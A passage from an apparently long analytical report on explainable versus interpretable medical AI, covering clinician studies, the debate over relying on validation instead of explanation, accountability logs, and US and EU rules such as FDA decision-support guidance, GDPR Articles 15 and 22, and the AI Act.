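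Tests with clinicians have been small and not very encouraging. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten clinicians used a prototype model to estimate gestational age. Its predictions reduced their errors considerably, but adding the explanations only lowered the average error from 15.7 to 14.3 days, which was not statistically significant. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of six clinicians in which prototypes and scores for medical attributes raised confidence in both right and wrong predictions.

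### How much accuracy is lost

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She reasons that limited data usually allow many different models to perform about equally well, and that a large collection of good models, which she calls a Rashomon set, probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a theory, and adds that finding the simple model can be a very hard computing problem. One method searches for the set of rules with the lowest value of

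share of patients misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, a model with five rules and 13% errors scores 0.13 + 0.05 = 0.18, and one with 12 rules and 10% errors scores 0.22. Lower is better, so the developer who chose that λ gives up three percentage points of accuracy for seven fewer rules. Rudin claims that such a loss of accuracy is usually unnecessary, at least for tables of meaningful measurements.

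| Task | Measure | Interpretable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia (Caruana and colleagues) | AUC, higher is better | 0.8576 | 0.8493 |
| Readmission within 30 days (Caruana and colleagues) | AUC, higher is better | 0.7833 | 0.7835 |
| Arthritis on knee X-rays (Koh and colleagues) | Typical error, lower is better | 0.418–0.435 | 0.441 |
| Bird species in photographs (Koh and colleagues) | Share misclassified, lower is better | 19.9–24.3% | 17.5% |

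The first two rows compare additive models with boosted decision trees, the better of two opaque methods that Caruana and colleagues tested. They leave out the neural networks from the 1990s, which beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data and so probably performed about as well as the additive model. The readmission data covered hundreds of thousands of patients and thousands of inputs, so additive models can handle large problems. On another of the 1990s datasets, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.77, much worse than a neural network's 0.86. A hospital that tries only the simplest interpretable method could therefore easily overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model.

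Results for images are more mixed. The healthcare overview *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) reports an accuracy of 87.27% for a variant of ProtoPNet and 88.54% for its baseline. Chen, Alfred and colleagues (2024), in *Intersection of Performance, Interpretability, and Fairness in Neural Prototype Tree*, combined prototypes with a decision tree to detect disease in three large collections of chest X-rays. Their larger trees outperformed a standard 152-layer network, but the smallest were the least accurate and had the largest gaps between age groups and between the sexes in the share of disease detected.

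The tree had to reach level 15 on the researchers' complexity scale to beat the standard network in one collection, and level 31 in the other two. Rudin herself cites research suggesting that people can hold only about seven items in mind, so a doctor could hardly grasp the larger trees as a whole. She replies that a large model can still give short explanations. For instance, a balanced tree with 31 branching points needs only five decisions for any one patient. This helps a doctor follow one prediction, but it doesn't help a hospital check the entire model.

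For many kinds of scan, there are still few interpretable designs to compare with other models. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, published in 2026, found that only 18.8% of studies included any form of explanation and that inherently interpretable designs were largely unexplored. Studies with explanations reported slightly better results at outlining tumours, but the difference was not significant. Most of them used Grad-CAM, which leaves the predictions unchanged, so the result provides little evidence about whether an interpretable design would make predictions worse.

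Building these models also takes more work, because doctors have to agree on the concepts and label them in the training images. In Koh and colleagues' knee study, however, a bottleneck model needed only about a quarter of the images to match the ordinary network. Rudin considers the extra effort preferable to using a flawed model for a high-stakes decision.

Rudin suggests that regulators could forbid an opaque model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a stricter version in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists. That would be close to impossible, because a critic could always say the developer hadn't tried hard enough to find one. Rudin's milder alternative is to require developers of opaque models to report how well interpretable ones perform. This is more practical and would produce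 the comparisons that are missing for scans.

### The fetal ultrasound study

*Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans* (Bashir, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest clinical evaluations of an interpretable design. The study's concept bottleneck model checks whether an ultrasound image of a fetus is good enough to measure. It outlines the anatomy, then rates properties of the image. For the thigh bone, these include whether each end is visible and whether the bone fills more than half of the picture (*Explainable fetal ultrasound quality assessment with progressive concept bottleneck models*, 2022). A sonographer can act on such an explanation immediately by moving the probe.

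The model classified 96.3% of test images correctly, but this figure includes a category of unrelated images that it always recognised. When it classified an image of the head as a standard view, it was right only 57% of the time. The researchers then used the model to select the best frames from 100 new scans recorded at two hospitals. Experts compared these frames with the ones the operators had chosen. They rated the two equal in 52.6% of cases, preferred the operator's in 24.5% and the model's in 22.8%.

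Two experts agreed with the model's outlines in 83.3% of cases and with its ratings of image properties in 74.2%. An interpretable model can therefore be faithful and still wrong, since experts often disputed the ratings behind its prediction. In the next test, 46 clinicians from six hospitals reviewed 12 images and found the outlines useful in 72.4% of their judgements and the ratings useful in 75.0%. Trainees found the ratings useful least often (66.7%), although they might be expected to need the feedback most.

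These are good results for acceptance, but Bashir and colleagues did not test whether the feedback improved scans or patient care. The clinicians couldn't correct the ratings, so the study left out the main advantage of a concept bottleneck. It also didn't compare the model with an opaque one explained by heat maps. The nearest comparison Ud Din and colleagues found concerns prostate MRI. Ten radiologists in one study rated heat maps and similar explanations poorly, while seven in another responded well to interactive explanations based on concepts. But the second study used a method that measures the influence of concepts after training, so its results don't show that the model itself has to be interpretable.

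### Clear models and missed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people make better use of a model whose workings they can see. In randomised experiments with 3,800 participants, they showed people models that gave identical predictions but differed in how many inputs they used and whether their workings were visible. People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped, and people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded these participants.

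The participants were predicting apartment prices, so doctors might do better in their own field. The result still seriously weakens the claim that a transparent model protects patients because its users will spot its errors. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments have produced "sometimes nonintuitive results", but that isn't a rebuttal. A better reply is that the experiments varied what people saw, not the model's quality. A hospital could have specialists inspect and correct an additive model before use, as in the asthma case, and then show doctors only the prediction and a short summary.

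Simplicity also doesn't guarantee that people will understand a model correctly. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, because staff entered normal values that way, and no patients had a recorded rate between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The additive model's graph still looks flat across that range, and a doctor could easily conclude that differences within it don't matter.

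Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, offers a better standard than simplicity. He argues that opacity is a problem in medicine because it can keep people from ensuring that a model works for new patients and from making good decisions with its help. He compares post-hoc explanation, reliance on demonstrated reliability, and interpretable design, and considers the last the most promising. The heart-rate graph shows why ensuring that a model works and making good decisions with it need separate tests. Caruana and colleagues noticed the graph's unusual shape, investigated, and found the gap in the data, which an opaque model would probably have hidden. But they were researchers with time to do this, and a doctor who has to decide quickly whether to admit a patient may be more like the people who missed the large mistakes.

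## Is good validation enough to justify using an opaque model?

A hospital can also use an opaque model without explanations and ask only for evidence that it works. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this in 2019. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on the question and found that they repeatedly returned to London's argument. The papers reached no consensus, and opinion did not move clearly in either direction over the six years they covered.

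### The comparison with drugs

London pointed out that doctors often don't know why a treatment works. They prescribe lithium to stabilise mood, for example, although its mechanism is uncertain. Blackman and Veerapen report that McCoy and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that evidence-based medicine doesn't require explainable models, gave acetaminophen, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery as further examples. A pharmaceutical chemist told Lewis, in *Mystery Mechanisms*, that few drugs would be left if medicine gave up those with unknown molecular mechanisms. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this a consistency argument, because it applies the same standard of evidence to models as to other medical interventions.

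London also thought that explanations could do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made a recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed that this was false. McCoy and colleagues gave the example of drugs for irregular heartbeats, which doctors prescribed after heart attacks to prevent deaths but which caused more deaths. A doctor who accepts a prediction because its heat map makes medical sense could be making a similar mistake.

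London also warned against giving up accuracy for explanations, and Blackman and Veerapen give a mathematical argument for this. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model cannot outperform the best model overall. This is correct, but developers have limited data and rarely find the best possible model. Suppose the best model of any kind would have a 5% error rate and the best interpretable one 6%. Training might still produce an opaque model with a 9% error rate and an interpretable one with 7%, because a more flexible model can more easily learn accidental patterns in the data. The argument also doesn't apply to adding a heat map to an opaque model, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

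The comparison with drugs understates what doctors know. They may not fully know how acetaminophen relieves pain, but they know how the liver breaks it down and why an overdose is dangerous, which helps them recognise patients at particular risk. Chan similarly argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023) that doctors who prescribe lithium know which factors they have weighed, and can decide against it if the patient is very different from the people in the trials.

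Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors can also compare a patient with the people in a model's training data. Doctors can do this for characteristics such as age and ethnicity if the manufacturer publishes them, but not for a feature that nobody knows the model uses, such as a chest drain. An explanation might help an auditor find such a feature.

### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the case for validation a philosophical basis called computational reliabilism. On this view, doctors are justified in believing a model's output if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma's example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Four kinds of evidence can show that such a system is reliable:

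- Verification and validation compare its results with known solutions and with real data.
- Robustness analysis checks whether a result depends on an artefact of the model.
- Its history shows where earlier uses succeeded or failed.
- Experts assess it using their knowledge of the field.

Expressed as probabilities, the claim is

P(next results are trustworthy | reliable system) > P(next results are trustworthy | earlier results were right by luck)

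This doesn't specify how reliable a system has to be. One that calculated 60% of doses correctly might satisfy the inequality, but no oncologist should use it. So a hospital also has to decide how many errors it can accept, which depends on how much harm they would do.

Durán and Jongsma object that explanation methods don't remove the problem of opacity, because the methods are opaque too. A doctor who trusts a heat map has to believe that it represents what the network did. But by their own standard, opacity alone is no reason to distrust a procedure. If tests can justify trust in an opaque model, they can also justify trust in an opaque explanation method. The better objection to current heat maps is that they have done poorly in such tests. Durán and Jongsma also describe transparency as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their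 claim that reliabilism doesn't require transparency.

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear. They argued that being justified in believing a prediction doesn't settle what a doctor is justified in doing. Suppose a model correctly identifies a premature baby as being at increased risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction and put safety first. A heat map or feature score wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because it is about which risk to take, not how the model reached its prediction.

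### Ersatz understanding

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues object, like Rudin, that a post-hoc explanation only imitates the opaque model. Users may therefore wrongly believe they understand the model better, which the paper calls "ersatz understanding". It recommends that regulators focus on how a device performs when its intended users operate it. Many doctors know little about the trials behind an approved drug but trust the experts who examined those trials, and they could trust a model in the same way.

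Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an inaccurate account can still provide understanding. Scientists learn from idealised models that are false, and the reasons human experts give often don't match how they reached their judgements. According to Blackman and Veerapen, Holm (2023) makes a similar comparison with the ideal gas law in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. The law ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them, but it predicts the behaviour of many gases well, and engineers know when it stops working.

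The gas law suggests that a fair test of an explanation is whether doctors can use it to predict what the model will do and can tell when those predictions are likely to fail. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change. But when Bilodeau and colleagues used SHAP scores for this purpose, the scores did little better than random guessing in most cases. A SHAP chart also doesn't show when it is likely to mislead. "Ersatz" is therefore a fair description of many current explanations, but it would not apply to a post-hoc method that passed the test.

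Hatherley and colleagues also argue that explanations can help doctors justify decisions, though they acknowledge that a stated reason may not be the real one. They imagine a manager who cites a lack of money when rejecting an improvement but is really worried about their own role. Lack of money is a good reason, but finding the money wouldn't change the decision. Similarly, if an explanation wrongly attributes a high risk score to potassium, correcting the potassium level won't lower the score.

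They propose combining post-hoc explanations with "institutional explanations", which cover why people should trust the developers, what the developers did to avoid bias and how they worked with users. This is sensible, but a hospital could ask for the same information about a model that has no heat maps. In *Data over dialogue* (2025), Hatherley complains that the focus on explanation has led researchers to neglect justification.

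### Do medical explanations need causes?

*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* gives a more ambitious reply to London. It argues that causes matter even where medical knowledge has gaps, because doctors usually want to change the course of a disease. In an emergency they look for a cause they can treat immediately, while in preventive medicine they look for earlier causes, such as a patient's lifestyle. The paper also describes Boge and Mosig's (2025) view that explanations from medical AI should be testable and tied to causal hypotheses.

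This is an argument for better explanations than most systems provide. The paper criticises a breast cancer system for relying on heat maps, which show at best a correlation between a region and the output and leave the doctor to follow the system uncritically. Its preferred example is a pneumonia detector that generates a slightly altered X-ray to show what would have changed the model's diagnosis. This reveals more about the model, but it doesn't show what would cure the patient.

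The demand for causes is also less convincing for models that diagnose than for models that recommend treatments. If a model reliably detects pneumonia, the doctor can use ordinary medical knowledge to treat the pneumonia. A model that recommends treatments needs causal evidence, but London could reply that a randomised trial provides better causal evidence than an explanation of the model does.

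### A drug stays the same, but a model's inputs change

*The Allure of Simplicity* argues that the results of drug trials carry over to ordinary care more readily than those of AI trials, because an acetaminophen tablet contains the same substance in every hospital while a model receives images from different scanners, operators and patients. Its example, which Blackman and Veerapen quote, is a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. The system outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the images unusable.

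Drugs can also work differently in new patients, such as those with poor kidney function, so the difference between drugs and models is a matter of degree. But that difference still means one good trial justifies less confidence in a model than in a drug. Blackman and Veerapen respond that poor performance elsewhere is a fault of the model and its training data, and that a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee good performance.

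Post-hoc explanations would help only a little here. A heat map might reveal that a model relies on a hospital marker before the developer sells it to other hospitals, but staff in Thailand didn't need one to see that the pictures were too dark. If disease is rarer at the new hospital, a heat map can be correct even though the alarm is probably false. The main answer to this objection is more validation, both at the hospital that will use the model and whenever its equipment or patients change.

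### The patient who is an exception

Validation measures performance across a group, and an individual patient may belong to a smaller group for which the model works badly. This could happen with a fracture detector:

| Patients | Number | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bones | 950 | 931 (98%) |
| A bone disease | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 951 (95.1%) |

A doctor who knows only the last row will trust the model far too much when the patient has the bone disease. Developers can solve this problem by testing the model separately on patients with that disease, but they can't test every combination of age, illness and earlier treatment, and some combinations are too rare to give a reliable figure.

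Drug trials have the same limitation, since a drug that helps most people may not help a particular patient. With many drugs, however, a doctor can monitor the patient and stop the treatment if it fails. If a model misses a fracture and the patient goes home, the doctor may not learn of the error for weeks.

A faithful explanation could help if it showed the exception. If the model mistook a deformity for a fracture, a heat map might highlight the deformity, and a radiologist would recognise it. But the map might show nothing unusual if the model missed a real fracture. An uncertainty estimate, or a warning that the patient is unlike those in the training data, would address this objection more directly, although developers would have to validate those too.

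### When the doctor disagrees

In a 2020 paper on the ethics of medical algorithms, Grote and Berens raised the concern that doctors can't rationally resolve a disagreement with a model if they can't follow its reasoning. Hatherley and colleagues call this the reconciliation problem. Some of the papers in Blackman and Veerapen's review conclude that a doctor whose diagnosis contradicts an opaque model's has no way to settle the conflict.

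Validation gives doctors a starting point for deciding whether to trust an opaque model when they disagree with it. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of patients and a model about 90%, both choose between the same two diagnoses, and their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree on 26 of every 100 patients. The model will be right in 18 of these cases (90% × 20%) and the doctor in eight (10% × 80%). Without any other information, the doctor should side with the model, which has a 69% chance of being right.

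In practice, doctors usually have other information. They may know that the patient took an overdose, or that the blood sample was spoiled, but they can't tell from the 69% whether the model accounted for this. They also rarely know their own accuracy for a particular kind of case. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* points out that a colleague's judgement can be as opaque as a model's, but a doctor can question the colleague.

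Post-hoc explanations are more likely to help with this objection than with any of the others. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the AI provided heat maps. Experts who saw explanations were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Defenders of explanations hope for this effect, but it isn't dependable. In the mammography experiment with 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions.

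Babic and colleagues suggest letting users request a model's outputs for variations of a case. Like the direct tests that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, this answers a specific question about the model without approximating it. But it is much harder to do with an X-ray than with blood test results.

### What the patient values

Durán and Jongsma discuss the worry that a model might rank treatments by how long they prolong life, even when a patient cares more about avoiding suffering. Suppose one treatment gives an 80% chance of surviving five years and a 40% chance of permanent nerve damage, while another gives 75% and 5%. A model that ranks by survival will recommend the first, though a violinist might reasonably choose the second.

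Durán and Jongsma reply that the threat to the patient's autonomy comes from the lack of choice, not from opacity. The system should list several suitable treatments, and the doctor should discuss their risks and side effects with the patient. The violinist could then make a good decision without knowing how the model calculated the figures, provided they were accurate. A SHAP chart of the survival prediction wouldn't include nerve damage. Gerdes similarly argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation can provide much of what patients and doctors need to make autonomous decisions.

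Patients may still want to know why they received a diagnosis. Hatherley and colleagues cite Bjerring and Busch, among other philosophers, for concerns about opaque medical AI, including its effect on patients' autonomy. Chan argues that explaining how doctors reached an upsetting diagnosis can give the patient some dignity and make denial less likely.

Blackman and Veerapen answer that patients already consent to treatment after an idiopathic diagnosis, where the cause is unknown, or a diagnosis of exclusion, where doctors have ruled out the alternatives. But a doctor who can't say what caused a disease can usually still say which symptoms and tests point to it, and one who has ruled out the alternatives can list them. An opaque model's output comes with neither kind of reason, which weakens the comparison. If a biopsy can confirm the model's diagnosis, the doctor can give the patient that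 result as a reason. If the model's output is the only evidence, a post-hoc explanation will help only if it is faithful.

Public opinion doesn't settle how much explanation patients are owed. Blackman and Veerapen cite research in which people trusted accurate systems more than understandable ones. But in the survey Refractor reported, most patients preferred a system whose steps they could see, even if it was somewhat less accurate.

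Babic and colleagues accept that accuracy isn't enough when a model is used to allocate scarce resources. If predicted kidney damage determines who gets a dialysis machine when there are too few, they think fairness may require rules that everyone can inspect in advance. They would use an interpretable model in that case, even if it were somewhat less accurate. A post-hoc explanation wouldn't suffice, because it would only approximate the rule that decided who got a machine.

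### The missing trials

London's comparison with drugs depends on thorough testing of the model, and he wanted prospective trials that compared models with existing care. But Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that most medical AI devices had reached the US market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and usually does so without a clinical trial.

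The numbers of trials and devices have both grown since. A 2024 review by Han and colleagues covered 86 randomised trials, while the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025. Even if each trial had tested a different authorised device, 1,344 devices would not have been tested in any of them. Newer trials will have narrowed the gap, but probably not by much.

Accuracy tests can't replace these trials. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard respond to the charge that favouring interpretability over accuracy is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that more accurate predictions don't necessarily improve patients' health, partly because people respond to an algorithm differently than to their own judgement or a colleague's advice. A doctor might ignore a very accurate model and follow a slightly less accurate one that they understand.

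This is a good reason to measure what happens to patients, but it doesn't show that explanations would make an accurate model more useful. The 45 emergency department physicians who received accurate pneumonia predictions with heat maps did not change their diagnoses. A trial could compare patients' outcomes with an opaque model alone, the same model with explanations, and an interpretable model. If patients did best with the opaque model alone, London's argument would justify using it for the patients and decisions in that trial, but not for dividing up dialysis machines.

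## Do explanations make anyone accountable, and does the law require them?

Even a model that does well in every trial will make errors that harm some patients, and somebody then has to answer for the harm. Accountability can mean giving reasons for a decision, bearing responsibility for its consequences, or being able to reconstruct what went wrong.

Suppose an emergency department uses a model that predicts sepsis. One patient's lactate result has not arrived, so the software assumes a normal value and calculates a risk of 4%. The doctor sends the patient home, and the patient returns the next day in septic shock. The table shows what three kinds of record could contribute.

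| | Explanation of the 4% | Log of inputs, outputs and staff actions | Validation record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | The doctor can say that a normal lactate lowered the score, if the explanation is faithful | The doctor can prove what was on the screen | The hospital can say why it trusted the model at all |
| Bearing responsibility | A court may ask whether the doctor should have noticed the assumed value | A court can see who received the score and what they did | A court can see whether anyone had tested the model with missing results |
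| Reconstructing the error | Investigators get a hint about where to look | Investigators can rerun the model with the true lactate | Investigators can tell whether such errors were known |

Investigators can do the most with the log. If it contains the inputs and the model version, they can find out whether the true lactate would have set off an alarm, and they can produce a SHAP chart months later. A saved chart doesn't contain everything needed to run the model again. For a language model, the log would also have to include the full prompt, any documents the system retrieved and the exact answer, since the same question may get a different answer next time.

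Logs can also reveal a pattern that no single explanation would. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a pilot in six US states in which AI helps decide whether Medicare will approve a treatment in advance. Records released after a lawsuit showed that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinician review, so clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The records showed the public how often human review changed the result, but they don't prove that the AI was wrong each time, because such a system may be meant to pass doubtful requests to people.

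An explanation can't determine who should be responsible, but it can shift the blame. If the screen listed "normal lactate" as a reason and the doctor knew that no result had arrived, it would be fair to ask why the doctor accepted the score. If the explanation was unfaithful and left lactate out, the doctor might be blamed for missing an error that wasn't visible on the screen.

Clinicians seem to expect institutions to take on much of this responsibility. In a November 2026 reanalysis of Dutch interviews from 2024, Mingels and Penders found that participants largely left trust and accountability to institutional structures. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for responding to uncertainty or errors when they used AI. The study was small, and the interviews were originally about what information people needed. Still, these clinicians lacked things that a better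 heat map would not provide, such as someone to call when a system fails or a clear rule about who is liable.

### The US exemption for software that clinicians can review

In 2016, the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

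1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal such as an ECG.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

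A chest X-ray detector remains a device under FDA oversight however well a heat map explains its results, because any software that analyses the X-ray fails the image condition for exemption from device regulation. Even for devices, FDA's 2024 transparency principles include the logic behind a result only "when available".

For a risk score based on ordinary records, the review condition matters more. FDA issued its current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version issued three weeks earlier. It recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended patients, the required inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the software point out facts about the individual patient that could affect the recommendation, including missing or unexpected values. In the sepsis example, a notice that the lactate was missing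 would have been more useful than a chart of feature scores.

FDA's recommendations cover the system, its performance and, to some extent, the individual output. FDA thinks it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. A SHAP chart might help with this, but it would leave out nearly everything else FDA recommends. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may find other ways to meet the condition.

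FDA also considers that software for urgent decisions fails the review condition, even if it provides an explanation, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to check the basis for its output. It notes that automation bias increases under time pressure. In one of its examples, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would remain a focus of FDA's oversight, even if both versions came with identical SHAP charts. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that FDA has not clarified when a decision counts as time-critical.

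The word "basis" leaves a more serious gap. If a language model recommends an antibiotic and quotes a guideline, the doctor has a medical basis to review, but the quotation may have had nothing to do with how the model chose the drug. FDA's advice on the review condition mostly concerns medical sources, data and studies. FDA also says developers may sometimes need usability tests, which could show whether clinicians understand the stated reasons but not whether those reasons reflect how the model reached its recommendation.

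Software that meets all four conditions is not subject to FDA's review of devices, so developers have a commercial incentive to give clinicians something to review. A developer who follows the guidance will still tell users how the software performed in tests, but FDA won't have examined those tests before the software goes on sale.

### A US disclosure rule about to end

Until 28 December 2026, a separate federal rule covers some of the tools that FDA doesn't review. It applies to electronic health record software that developers submit for federal certification, which hospitals need for some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic, these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how developers validated it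 and how well it performs. These attributes describe the tool as a whole, so a heat map or SHAP plot for one patient could not satisfy the rule.

ONC, which runs the certification programme, published the figures on hospitals' predictive models under its former name, ASTP. In October 2026, it issued a deregulatory rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which removes the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools (The National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, 2026).

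ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care and that compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule should deal with algorithm safety. ONC expects the whole deregulatory package, which covers much more than AI, to save about $1.5 billion. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the disclosures, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

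ONC is probably right that few doctors read such documents on a night shift. But its evidence came from developers, who bore the cost of the rule, and doctors weren't the most important readers. A hospital committee could use the disclosures to decide whether to buy a tool, and later to check whether it performed as the developer had promised. Hospitals can still demand this information in their contracts, although a small hospital may have little bargaining power. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

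Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule will be the only federal safeguard left for tools outside FDA's review. That makes the exemption for reviewable software harder to defend, because Congress exempted these tools on the assumption that users would have enough information to judge them.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, and the conditions are stricter when the decision uses health data. If consent or a contract permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the result. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation. The word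 appears only in the introductory recitals, which are not binding.

Article 15 lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question in February 2025 (Case C-203/22). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment, and the customer wanted to know how the credit agency had made that assessment.

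The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data to obtain the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough. Telling the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different might be acceptable. If the agency believed that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to the authority or court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

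A post-hoc explanation that misrepresents the model would fail this test, because it doesn't describe what the system actually applied. Counterfactuals also fit the Court's suggested approach better than SHAP does. In the earlier sepsis example, the controller (the organisation responsible for the data) could rerun model A with a normal lactate to see how the result would change, whereas lactate's SHAP score would understate the difference. A heat map would be even less useful, because a coloured area doesn't show a patient what change in the image would have altered the result.

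The ruling may not help many patients, however, because doctors usually make the final decision. A radiologist who considers a model's output and then diagnoses pneumonia hasn't made a solely automated decision. The distinction is less clear when staff nearly always follow a model's score. In December 2023, in an earlier case about credit scoring, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. A hospital that routinely let a score determine who received a service might therefore fall under Article 22, but neither judgment concerned medicine.

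### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act has more direct rules for medical AI, but most of them don't apply yet. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk under the Act because it is a medical device that an independent body has to assess. Other systems count as high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists their use. The list includes deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, setting health insurance prices and triaging emergency patients.

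Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Developers have to describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable". The article therefore mainly requires information about the system and evidence of its performance. A developer could include a heat map but would still have to supply the other required information.

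Article 14 requires developers to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and overrule it. The article mentions interpretation tools as one possible aid, so a SHAP plot might help a developer to comply. But in the respiratory failure trial, explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model, which suggests that a regulator should not accept a plot as proof of effective oversight.

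Two other duties deal more directly with who is responsible and with reconstructing what happened. Hospitals will have to give the people who oversee a system adequate training, authority and support, which is close to what the Dutch clinicians lacked. High-risk systems will have to record events automatically, and hospitals will normally have to keep the logs for at least six months. A patient may not discover a missed cancer until much later, so a hospital that wants to investigate such cases should keep the logs longer.

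A 2026 amendment delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already on the market by then generally fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, so a hospital could keep using an older detector for years without these protections. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* also describes a mechanism that allows the European Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where medical device law already has similar ones.

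Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to ask the organisation that used a high-risk system for a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage software that places a patient at the back of the queue. Most scan readers are high-risk only as medical devices, so a patient whose cancer was missed by one generally could not use this right.

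The start date of Article 86 is less certain. The amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, where the original start date was 2 August 2026. However, the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so patients may find it hard to use the right before December 2027.

A SHAP chart wouldn't satisfy Article 86 by itself. If a nurse placed the patient in the queue after reading a risk score, the hospital would have to explain what part the score played and what else the nurse considered. That explanation would be closer to what Ploug and Holm thought patients needed than the explanations most post-hoc methods give.

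### What each rule requires

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What it mainly requires | Would a heat map or SHAP plot be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | In force | A basis that clinicians can review; FDA recommends information about the system, its performance and the patient | No. Image software can't qualify, and a SHAP plot covers only a small part |
| US source attributes | Ends on 28 December 2026 | Information about the system and evidence of performance | No |
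| GDPR Article 15 | In force | An explanation of how personal data produced an automated result | Probably not. A tested counterfactual is more suitable |
| GDPR Article 22 | In force | Limits on automated decisions, with human intervention and a way to contest permitted ones | No |
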